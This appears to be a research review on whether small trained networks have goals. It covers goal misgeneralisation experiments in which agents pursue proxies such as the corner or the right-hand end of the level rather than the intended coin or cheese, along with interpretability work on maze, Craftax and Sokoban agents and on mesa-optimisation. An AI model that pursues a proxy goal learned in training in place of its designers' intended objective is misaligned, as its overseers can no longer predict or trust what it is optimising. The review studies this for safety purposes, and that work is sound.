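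*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that no formal measure of goal-directedness can be objective, and that a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. Its first example is a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one searching for cheese. Another example replaces the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

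MEG gives every policy a score of zero when there is no cheese, as the paper acknowledges, so wandering mice don't score as wanting cheese. But a mouse that loves cheese would also get zero. A score reveals a goal only in environments where pursuing that goal makes a difference. This is a reason to test a network in well-chosen environments, but it doesn't make the result subjective.

The paper's objection about the granularity of goals is better. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or merely to have it. One can always add another condition to a goal, and the behaviour seen so far may fit the goal with or without it. According to the paper, the precise definitions needed to avoid this ambiguity are impractical outside toy examples.

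Many small networks operate in toy environments, where objects have few properties. A simulated coin has a position, a colour and a shape, but no chemical composition or legal owner. Researchers can vary each property in turn, so they have far fewer possible goals to distinguish than they would with a real coin. Some ambiguity will remain, but they can test whether the platform-game agent was pursuing the coin or the right-hand end of the level by moving the coin.

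The paper also considers two mice that choose their moves at the same time. If they compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious obstacle for AI systems that deal with people and each other. It matters less for Pong, where the opponent is a fixed program and can be treated as part of the environment.

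According to the paper, measuring goal-directedness from a network's internals has these problems too. In its experiment, neither linear nor non-linear classifiers could tell from the raw weights of up to 1,000 small linear networks which of two sorting tasks each network had learned. The tasks differed in the position and spread of the two groups of points. The paper attributes the classifiers' failure to *multiple realisability*, meaning that so many different settings of the weights can do the same job that the weights have no recognisable mark of the goal.

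The experiment supports a much weaker conclusion. Anyone with a network's weights can run it on points from both tasks and see which it sorts correctly. If it does better on one task, the weights contain the answer and the classifier failed to extract it. If it does equally well on both, the two tasks didn't produce different behaviour, and there was no difference in goals to find. The paper acknowledges that the failure may be due to the kind of classifier used. A network that sorts points also has no outcome to steer towards, so even a successful classifier would have told us little about objectives. The result is a good reason to be cautious about inferring goals directly from raw weights, but it isn't evidence against studying what a network computes when it runs.

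The paper's conclusion is milder than its title. It concludes that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

### Relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They argue that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a *reference frame*, which consists of four choices:

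1. where the system ends and its surroundings begin
2. which variables to use in deciding whether the system causes its own actions
3. what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal
4. which changes in behaviour count as adapting

For a neural network, the boundary between agent and environment could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers, with the earlier layers counted as part of the environment. A fixed policy counts as adaptive if adapting only means producing different actions for different inputs, but not if it means coming to respond differently to the same input. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a reward function that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour.

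Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary but also suggest that predictive power could be a principle for choosing among frames. If that is right, some frames are better than others for a given purpose. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave it to later work to define frames formally and prove that agency depends on them.

A claim can depend on a frame and still be meaningful. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and both speeds are matters of fact. Similarly, once we have fixed the mouse's choices, its options and the utility function, anyone who calculates its score will get 0.19. Physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has such rules for goal-directedness, so two researchers with different frames may be unable to say how their results are related. They can still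 state their frames and check each other's calculations.

The observer's starting opinion matters less when the evidence is strong. Someone who began by thinking agents a million times likelier than devices would still conclude, by more than 250 to 1, that the triangle running in circles was a device. The conclusion that the triangle travelling to the magenta balloon was an agent is less secure, since starting odds of 1,000 to 1 against agents would reverse it. Disagreements about which goals and devices to include are harder to resolve, as in the case of the triangle that switched goals.

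*Math for AI safety* (2026) says that goals and beliefs still need a definition precise enough to measure them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists conditions under which behaviour alone could in principle identify an agent's goal. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to design new environments for the agent, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalise perfectly. Language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. A small network in a simulator almost fully meets the conditions on the observer, since researchers can record every input and change the environment as they like. It doesn't meet the conditions on the agent, because it makes mistakes and may fail in unfamiliar environments. When it fails, researchers have to decide whether it was pursuing a different goal or had stopped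 pursuing any.

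## Experiments on trained agents in changed environments

Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments intended to distinguish trained agents that pursue the wrong goal from ones that stop doing anything sensible. The work dates from 2021 and 2022, and most later experiments with small agents build on it.

### Four experiments

The games come from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games in which a program generates a new layout for every level. Each agent was a feedforward network that received one frame at a time and had no memory. Layers of filters processed the frame and fed two outputs. The *actor* gave a probability for each action, and the *critic* estimated the reward still to come. Langosco and colleagues trained the networks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, normally on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. They then changed one thing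 about the levels and tested the agents without further training.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the far right | Coin anywhere reachable | Usually ran past the coin to the far right |
| Maze, first version | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze, second version | A yellow line, placed at random | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem |
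| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the platform game CoinRun, only the coin earns a reward, but the agent ran past it in the test levels. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so it had not lost its ability to play. It picked up the coin somewhat more often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, which suggests that the coin had a little influence on the agent's behavior.

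Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) charted this result in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an early write-up of the project. One reader estimated that the failure rate had fallen to about a third. The reader also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the coin's position varied more.

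In the first maze, the researchers also let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training. With a larger region, the agents found the cheese more often in the test, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The keys-and-chests agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent sometimes spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys in the top right of the screen, which only show the keys it already holds. This behavior fits "head for anything that looks like a key" better than "collect as many keys as possible", the objective Langosco and colleagues ascribe to the agent.

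### Colour or shape

In the second maze, the agent went to the yellow gem instead of the red line in 89% of 102 trials. This count excludes trials in which the agent could reach the gem only by going through the line. The result looks like a preference for colour over shape.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examined this result with more than 1,000 agents and found a flaw in the images. The game draws each frame at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. This made lines disappear about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. So in some of the original trials, the agent may have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line.

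The researchers drew new objects that stayed visible and used small mazes without dead ends, where a trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object and an agent moving at random needed 96. They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the levels it trains on. Most of these agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers made the line green, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

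The likely explanation is that computers store images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line in either the red or the green channel. To an agent that used the green channel, a green line would look just like the line it had trained on, while an agent that used the red channel would hardly see the green line and would go to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this on plain black backgrounds. Agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. Some agents didn't fit the pattern, including one that preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem.

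So "it wants yellow things" was a poor description of many of these agents, even though it fitted the original trials. The agents went efficiently to one object or the other, so ascribing a goal to them may still be useful. But the goal would have to be something like "reach whatever is bright in the green channel", which an observer would be unlikely to guess.

Brown and Young found the opposite ranking in their maze agents, which had 4.8 million parameters each. Shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour, and being a cross mattered most. The two studies used different objects, colours and image sizes, so neither ranking is likely to hold for small networks in general.

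### A definition tested on artificial paths

Under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, a policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and its behaviour there is, on average, more probable for an agent than for a device. They calculate these probabilities with the method from *Agents and Devices*. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that their definition is precise about goal-directedness but doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

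They tested the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares.

| Type of behaviour | How the researchers produced the path | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | Shortest path to a fixed goal | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Shortest path to the old goal after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random moves, unless the path met the memorised route | 0.0674 |
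| Correct generalisation | Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

According to the paper's appendix, the researchers generated all of these paths by rule, without using a network, and designed the misgeneralising ones to match what they had seen in the maze agents. The 0.9999 is therefore the probability for an idealised imitation of those agents. Langosco and colleagues never calculated it for the networks that played CoinRun or the mazes, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They base their claim that those networks pursued a goal on watching them play.

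The comparison also gave the agent description an advantage, because the devices could respond only to the type of square in front of them, while the agents had access to their position on the grid. A device with a stored move for each of the 400 squares could have reproduced the misgeneralising paths exactly, but the calculation didn't include one. Including it would probably not have changed the result. The penalty for learning a stored move is about 1.4 on the logarithmic scale for each new square, while the penalty for picking one goal out of 400 is about 6 in total, so the goal would be the better description after about five steps.

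A more serious omission is that none of the four types of path came from a competent reflex, such as "go right, and go up when blocked". The capability failures were mostly random. The device description scored 69, almost the same as the 69.3 for guessing among four moves for 50 steps, so "device" here meant little more than noise. The test shows that the definition can be used to separate purposeful movement from aimless movement, but not a goal from a good rule of thumb, which is the distinction critics of small networks ask about.

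### Is "move right" a goal or a reflex?

The CoinRun agent could have learned to reach the wall at the end of the level, since the coin was always next to it. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. That rules out reaching the wall as its behavioural objective, and they conclude that the objective was to move right.

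However, an agent that only pressed the right button would also have gone through the wall. In their write-up, jbkjr and Langosco call "move right" an "action space proxy" because it is simple to express as actions. A description of which actions to take, with no mention of a result, is close to a device description. In a comment on the write-up, Jacob Hilton, who had led an earlier study of a CoinRun network, expressed no doubt that the agent was after the end of the level rather than the coin. The evidence favors the end of the level over the coin as the agent's goal, but it does much less to show whether the agent was trying to reach any location.

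In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and compared the trained agent with a crude reflex that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. Over 50,000 levels, the reflex picked up the coin 55.50% of the time and the trained agent 59.13%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

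These figures are good evidence that the agent wasn't seeking the coin. They are weaker evidence that it had only a reflex, because Armstrong and colleagues counted coins, not how often each player reached the far right. Avoiding monsters also takes more than pressing one button. Neither group tried a level where the agent had to go left before it could go further right.

The first maze comes closer to such a test. The program generates mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two squares, so the way to the top right corner often starts by going down or left. A reflex of moving up and right would soon get stuck in a dead end. The trained agent reached the corner in mazes it had never seen, which is the kind of flexibility that Nagel called plasticity. It is therefore a better example of a behavioural objective than the CoinRun agent, although CoinRun is the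 more famous case. (Researchers have since studied the inside of a similar maze network.)

### An actor and a critic that disagree

When the wall was permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent went through it, where the coin had been during training. If the actor had been trying to reach the situations that the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

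Langosco and colleagues also gave the critic 950 images from various stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, but the critic rated being next to the wall highest, and the actor moved right.

The actor's actions can conflict with the critic's estimates because the critic doesn't choose the actions. During training, the critic's estimates help determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and the learning algorithm adjusts the actor accordingly. Deleting the critic after training would not change how the agent plays.

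This makes it misleading to speak of *the* objective of the whole network. Anyone who took the objective from the critic, the only part built to evaluate situations, would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall, and would have been wrong all 114 times. The critic's ratings are not an internal objective in the sense used here, because the network doesn't use them to select actions. The actor might evaluate outcomes itself, but this experiment gives no evidence that it does.

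The disagreement between the agent's actions and its evaluations doesn't count against ascribing a behavioural objective, which depends only on what the agent does. Animals can also act against their own evaluations, as the rats with 500 rewards did.

Langosco and colleagues write that goal misgeneralisation can happen without internal optimisation, and that their experiments neither demonstrate nor address it. The objection that these networks haven't been shown to search or plan therefore doesn't contradict their claims. They also accept that other objectives might explain the same behaviour.

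### The shortcut reading

A rival interpretation is that the agents merely learned *shortcuts*, which are features that correlate with success in the training data but don't cause it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention image classifiers that labelled skin lesions as malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. We need not suppose that such a classifier has a goal involving rulers, and the maze agent may have used the corner in the same way.

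*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows how an agent can create a shortcut through its own behaviour. In the paper's maze, an agent with memory sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to walk to the goal of the same colour. Once it has learned to take one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because it can infer the correct goal from its location. When the researchers added ice that made the agent slide from one path to the other, its performance dropped sharply.

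Suppose the agent has forgotten the signal and slides on a patch of ice from the green path onto the purple one. It should then walk competently to the purple goal. An observer could say that it now wants to reach the purple goal, but the rule "from this square, go that way" explains the behaviour just as well and also explains why sliding changed the agent's apparent goal. This kind of case most strongly supports the shortcut reading, because the agent stays competent and appears to have a new goal, yet describing it as a simple device predicts more.

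A habit of this kind depends partly on how the researchers train the agent. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, uses a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. The agent starts near the key, so during training it always has the key by the time it gets to the door. If it learns to rely on location alone and then starts a test next to the door, it tries to open the door without the key. In Suau's experiments, agents failed in tests of this sort when training weighted each action by the total reward expected from it, but coped when training used the *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the average for what the agent perceives. Suau proves that the advantage contains the factor

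$$1 - P(s, a \mid \text{what the agent perceives})$$

where $P$ is the probability of the actual situation $s$ and action $a$. If the agent nearly always has the key when it is at the door, $P$ might be 0.95 for that case and 0.05 for being there without the key. The factors are then 0.05 and 0.95, so the rare case gets far more weight whenever it occurs. It isn't a complete cure. Suau and colleagues had trained their maze agents with PPO, which normally uses advantages, and Suau found that details such as the batch size also matter.

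*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* distinguishes shortcut *policies* from shortcut *reward functions*. A shortcut policy is a rule that works along familiar routes. An agent with a shortcut reward function acts as if it were rewarded for the wrong thing, and can do so in unfamiliar layouts too. The agent on the ice seems to have learned a shortcut policy. The agent in the first maze experiment fits a shortcut reward function better, because it still reached the corner when every maze was new.

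Blüml and colleagues built a version of Pong in which the opponent's paddle stays still after returning the ball, which should make the game no harder. They describe agents that fail such tests as misaligned because these agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. But as with the hidden paddle, an agent that merely stops playing well has relied on a shortcut, and we don't need to ascribe a second goal to it.

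The shortcut and goal readings are compatible in the maze case. The corner is a shortcut because it coincided with the cheese's location in training, which explains why the agent goes there. But the agent's behaviour is still organised around reaching the corner, and the shortcut reading would rule out a goal only if a direct rule also explained how the agent finds its way there.

### Mixed and partial goals

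Shah and colleagues extended the experiments to agents whose environment changes as they act. In one game, an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters. Shah and colleagues trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, with monsters almost always around, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone, though it didn't ignore the apples completely. Its behaviour was somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields only when there are monsters".

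Another of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and had trained alongside an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that went in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, even though it received its past rewards as an input. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck. The same network can show goal misgeneralisation after one change and a capability failure after another.

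The minimax regret study (2025) examined what share of training levels must separate the intended goal from the proxy to prevent misgeneralisation. The researchers rebuilt the corner maze and the keys-and-chests game, and added a maze with cheese on a dish, where the agent might learn to look for the dish instead of the cheese. With ordinary training, agents misgeneralised in the first two games until that share reached about 10%. In the dish maze, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. The misgeneralising agents scored highly on the proxy goal, which is direct evidence that they were still competent.

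There is a simple reason why rare levels have little effect. If the cheese is worth 1 point and is away from the corner in 1% of levels, always going to the corner costs at most 0.01 points per level on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may never correct this. The study's alternative is to select levels by *regret*, the gap between the best possible score on a level $\ell$ and the score of the current policy $\pi$:

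$$G(\pi;\ell) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\ell) - V(\pi;\ell)$$

For an agent that always goes to the corner, regret is close to 0 when the cheese is there and can be close to 1 when it isn't, so training concentrates on the levels that expose the mistake. The best version of this method prevented misgeneralisation in all three games, even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original levels distinguished the goals. That version had to calculate the best possible score exactly, which can rarely be done outside toy games. When the researchers estimated the score instead, one of the regret methods did worse on the keys and chests game than ordinary training did.

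The study also tested agents in a single maze with the cheese in 122 different places. Agents that had seen more informative levels found the cheese in more places, and some agents found it in certain places but not others. Neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" accurately describes those agents. This gives some support to critics who see a patchwork of rules. It also shows that an agent can have a behavioural objective to a greater or lesser degree.

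Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their model gives each feature, such as red or cross-shaped, a value that training can raise. In a simplified version of the model, training on an object raises its total value to a fixed level, and each feature gets a share of the increase based on how easily the network learns it.

For example, suppose the fixed level is 5 and shapes receive four times the share of colours. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 1. If the agent then trains on a red ring, "red" already supplies 1 of the 5 points. The remaining 4 split into 3.2 for "ring" and 0.8 for "red". The agent now values crosses at 4 and rings at 3.2, so the model predicts that it will choose a blue cross over a blue ring about 69% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded rings.

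The real agents showed the same general effects. Features that appeared in both stages of training became stronger and held back the learning of new ones. The full model used the same 57 fitted settings for all 298 agents in an enlarged experiment. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. By Dennett's standard this is a real pattern, since a few dozen numbers predict much of what networks with millions of parameters will do in new mazes. But the pattern is one of attractions to features, and it does not show whether the networks represent the objects as goals.

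Brown and Young used one network design and one training method, and trained only one agent for each training history. They argue that many similar histories partly make up for the lack of repeated runs. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that changing only the random seed could reverse an agent's preference, so some of the preferences Brown and Young measured may be due to chance in training.

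## What is found inside small trained networks

An agent's choices in new mazes can show where it tends to go, but researchers have to study what the network computes to learn how it produces that tendency. They might look for the structure described in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a note written under Hubinger's guidance. The note counts an agent as mechanistically goal-directed if one can separate it into a goal and a process that optimises for that goal. The part that holds the goal should be fairly compact, and the process should be able to reach the goal in a wide range of environments.

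The note's example is a maze solver, which could use a good set of heuristics or a depth-first search (following one passage to its end, then backing up to the last junction and trying another). A commenter objected that the two solvers would behave alike only in the mazes somebody had tried. That is usually true, but it may be hard to guess in which mazes they would differ, and looking inside the solver can be quicker than searching for such mazes.

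Researchers can test for a goal inside a network in three steps.

1. Train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to read the supposed target from the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output.
2. Change those activations and check that the agent's actions change too. This step matters because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses.
3. Write in a different target and see whether the agent competently pursues that one instead.

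### The maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which often head for the top right corner instead of the cheese. During this network's training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five region in that corner. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 layers of filters.

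In about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. The researchers then predicted its choice from three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. These predictions were right 82.4% of the time, with a little over a third fewer errors than always predicting the cheese.

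Even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to the cheese, the agent was more likely to go for it when the straight-line distance from the fork was shorter. This is odd for a planner, which should treat cheese just behind a wall as far away if the only route to it takes 30 steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that context determines which it pursues. The same results would also fit a network with two attractions, one of which fades with distance.

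About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that correspond to positions in the maze. By looking at these grids, the researchers found 11 channels with high values wherever the cheese was.

To test whether the network used the 11 channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in only 11%. So the channels affect the agent mainly by encoding where the cheese is, though they carry a little other information.

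Then the researchers set a single activation in one of these channels to a high value at a spot of their choosing. The agent often went to that spot and ignored the real cheese. They measured how well this worked by the typical probability of each step along the direct route:

$$\left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

Averaged over all the squares of small mazes, the probability per step of following the route to the chosen square was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. An agent with a probability of 0.695 at every step would complete a ten-step route without deviating only about 2.6% of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour. The agent was harder to steer towards squares far from its usual path to the corner. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking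 the cheese.

Mini and colleagues call these channels a goal representation, but it may be more accurate to call them a record of where the cheese is. Warming a thermostat's sensor with your hand turns the heating off by changing the reading, not the set temperature. Similarly, editing a channel makes the network respond as if the cheese were somewhere else. A stricter test would leave the cheese's recorded position alone and make the agent head for something other than cheese. The researchers also identified channels for the cheese but not for the corner, which is the more interesting target because nobody intended the agent to pursue it.

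The result still counts against the idea that a small network contains only links from situations to single actions. Changing one number in the middle of the network can alter where the agent ends up, and the rest of the network then works out much of the route. We would need to know how it does this to tell whether it searches.

A channel that activates at the cheese doesn't show whether the target is cheese, a yellow patch or a certain shape. Researchers can narrow this down by changing the object and checking whether the channel still activates. They could not do this with the raw weights of the 1,000 linear networks in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

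### The Craftax agent

Craftax is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and earns rewards for increasingly difficult achievements. Since many achievements depend on earlier ones, the game seems a good place to look for an agent that keeps a goal and works towards it.

In 2025 a researcher trained an agent on this game for a billion steps and then looked for its goals. The network was a transformer, the design used for language models, with about 5 million parameters and access to a store of past observations. Probes on its activations predicted well which of several plausible goals the agent was pursuing. But probes given only the raw observation did just as well, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make it clear what to do next. Adding the probes' learned directions to the agent's activations didn't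 make it pursue other goals.

The comparison with the raw observation is a demanding test of whether the network has computed something that isn't already evident in its input, and an agent could have a goal without doing so. The maze network might well fail this test too, since the position of the cheese is visible in the picture of the maze. The failure to redirect the Craftax agent is more informative, although these probes could find only information stored in a linear form.

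The researcher had more success with the weights. The researcher trained a copy of the agent further on a different reward, such as one for killing cows, and the copy became good at that task. The researcher then transplanted some of the copy's weights into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, were enough to make the original do as well as the copy.

The researcher interprets the agent as having reflexes tied to particular goals, which can be partly redirected, but no long-range reasoning that could be applied to any goal. Strengthening the reflexes that lead to coal, for example, might be enough to make the agent gather coal. This fits the results, but the transplant is weak evidence about what the original agent contained, because the new weights came from extra training. It does show how small a change is enough to redirect the agent. Similarly,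 reversing the signs of two of the three adjustable numbers in the Pong rule makes the paddle move away from the ball, but this is no reason to conclude that those two numbers had stored a goal.

### The Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull them, so pushing a box into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and an eight-by-eight playing area.

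The best-studied Sokoban network has 1.29 million parameters (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*). It is the smallest of the three agents and is smaller than the standard network for Pong. The evidence of planning is also much stronger for this network than for the other two.

Its design helps to explain this. The network runs its three layers three times before every move, so a small set of weights performs nine layers of computation. It also keeps its activations from one move to the next, so it can continue an unfinished calculation. Its designers used model-free training and did not build in a model of the game or a search procedure.

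In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent of this design that solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They guessed that the network might store, for each square, the direction in which a box will next leave it and the direction from which the agent will next enter it. Either value could also be "never", if that will not happen.

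Probes confirmed the guess. Each probe's score, from 0 to 1, combined the share of its positive answers that were right with the share of real cases it found. A probe using a small patch of the middle layer's activations scored 0.93 at predicting which squares a box would next leave by moving up, while a probe using the same patch of the visible board scored 0.40. Together, the predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes that used activations to predict the agent's move two or more steps ahead did only slightly better than probes that used the board alone, so the network seems to store its plan as a map rather than a list of moves.

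Taufeeque and colleagues found that such a probe could predict the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

The agent's plans also improve when it has more time before acting. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five steps at the start of a level, its stored routes became better predictions of its later moves. They also built 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs. It normally solved none of them, but it solved most when given time before moving. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) observed that the agent often gains some of this time by walking in a circle before doing anything irreversible, and that its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

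To test whether the agent acts on its plans, Bush and colleagues used levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to mark the short route as "never" and added an arrow at the start of the long one. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases when the edit concerned its own path, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% when it concerned the path of a box. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 4% to 34% of cases. In the successful cases the agent still solved the puzzle, so the edit had changed its plan without changing its objective.

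### How the Sokoban network plans

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights.

1. Some filters detect the agent, the boxes and the targets, and mark possible moves on the squares next to them.
2. Other filters lengthen these paths by a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
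3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same filters pass these values back along the path and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative form.
4. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.
5. A few further channels read the next move from the finished path.

The researchers then checked that the network depends on these paths. Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that hold them cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the difference is not due only to the number of channels erased. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, counting the outer walls, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers used what they had learned to strengthen the path-lengthening filters by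 a factor of 1.4.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that small networks lack the organisation for an objective. Bush and colleagues found stored routes even in a single-layer version, which solved 84.9% of unseen levels after less training. Most small networks may still not plan. The Craftax agent has about four times as many parameters and shows no sign of planning. Each network would have to be tested, since its size doesn't show whether it plans.

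### Does the Sokoban network have an internal objective?

The two Taufeeque studies differ on whether the network searches. The 2024 study defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this, because the researchers found neither values for plans nor several plans present at once. The 2025 study examined a level with two equally good routes, found both present in the network, and identified the mechanism that chooses between them. These findings remove much of the reason for the earlier conclusion.

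Taufeeque and colleagues now say that their network settles whether an agent can be a mesa-optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues define as a trained network that runs its own search and explicitly represents an objective function. The evidence is convincing for the search but weaker for the objective function.

The closest thing to such a function is the strength of the path activations. It behaves somewhat like an estimate of value, since targets strengthen a path, obstacles weaken it, and the agent takes the strongest path. But the agent loses 0.1 points for every step, and the activations don't reflect this penalty. The agent prefers short routes only because a short path usually joins up before a long one. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

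The network's preference for short routes comes from the speed at which paths grow, and isn't written down anywhere as a preference. The same may be partly true of the aim of getting boxes onto targets, which is built into where the paths start and end. The Sokoban network does well on Ngo and colleagues' looser test of choosing behaviour by predicting outcomes. It is a borderline case under Hubinger and colleagues' stricter definition, which is hard to apply here because, as they admit, they have no precise definition of an optimiser.

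| Agent | Parameters | What researchers found inside | What their edits did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 3.5 million | 11 channels that mark the cheese | Often moved the agent's destination |
| Craftax | About 5 million | No information about goals beyond what the agent could see | Changed what it pursued, using weights from a retrained copy |
| Sokoban | 1.29 million | Routes that it extends, prunes and chooses between | Changed the route but not the end |

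None of these experiments fully passes the third step of the test. Nobody has replaced "boxes on targets" with an unrelated goal and seen the Sokoban network plan for that goal instead. Its planning filters are so closely fitted to boxes and targets that this may not be possible.

### Networks that run on many separate rules

Some networks do turn out to be collections of heuristics, including several very large ones. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, answer sums such as 226 − 68. They found that the models use heuristics rather than memorised answers or a general method like the one children learn at school.

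Individual units respond to simple patterns in the numbers and make certain answers a little more likely. When the smaller Llama model is subtracting, one unit makes answers between 150 and 180 more likely. Several of these imprecise rules can together identify a single answer. For example, if a second unit favoured answers ending in 8 and a third favoured answers from 155 to 165, only 158, the correct answer, would fit all three.

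About 200 units per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers classified 91% of the most important units as heuristics of a recognisable type, although a unit needed only a 60% overlap with a type to count. They call the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

The larger Llama model has about 54,000 times as many parameters as the Sokoban planner, so large networks can run on a bag of heuristics too.

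Work on the board game Othello shows how much a bag of heuristics can achieve. OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves from records of random games. It receives only the list of moves, but probes can use its activations to classify each square as empty, the current player's or the opponent's with over 99% accuracy.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, concludes that the network works out the state of the board from many local rules. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct its errors. The researchers say they can't rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside the rules.

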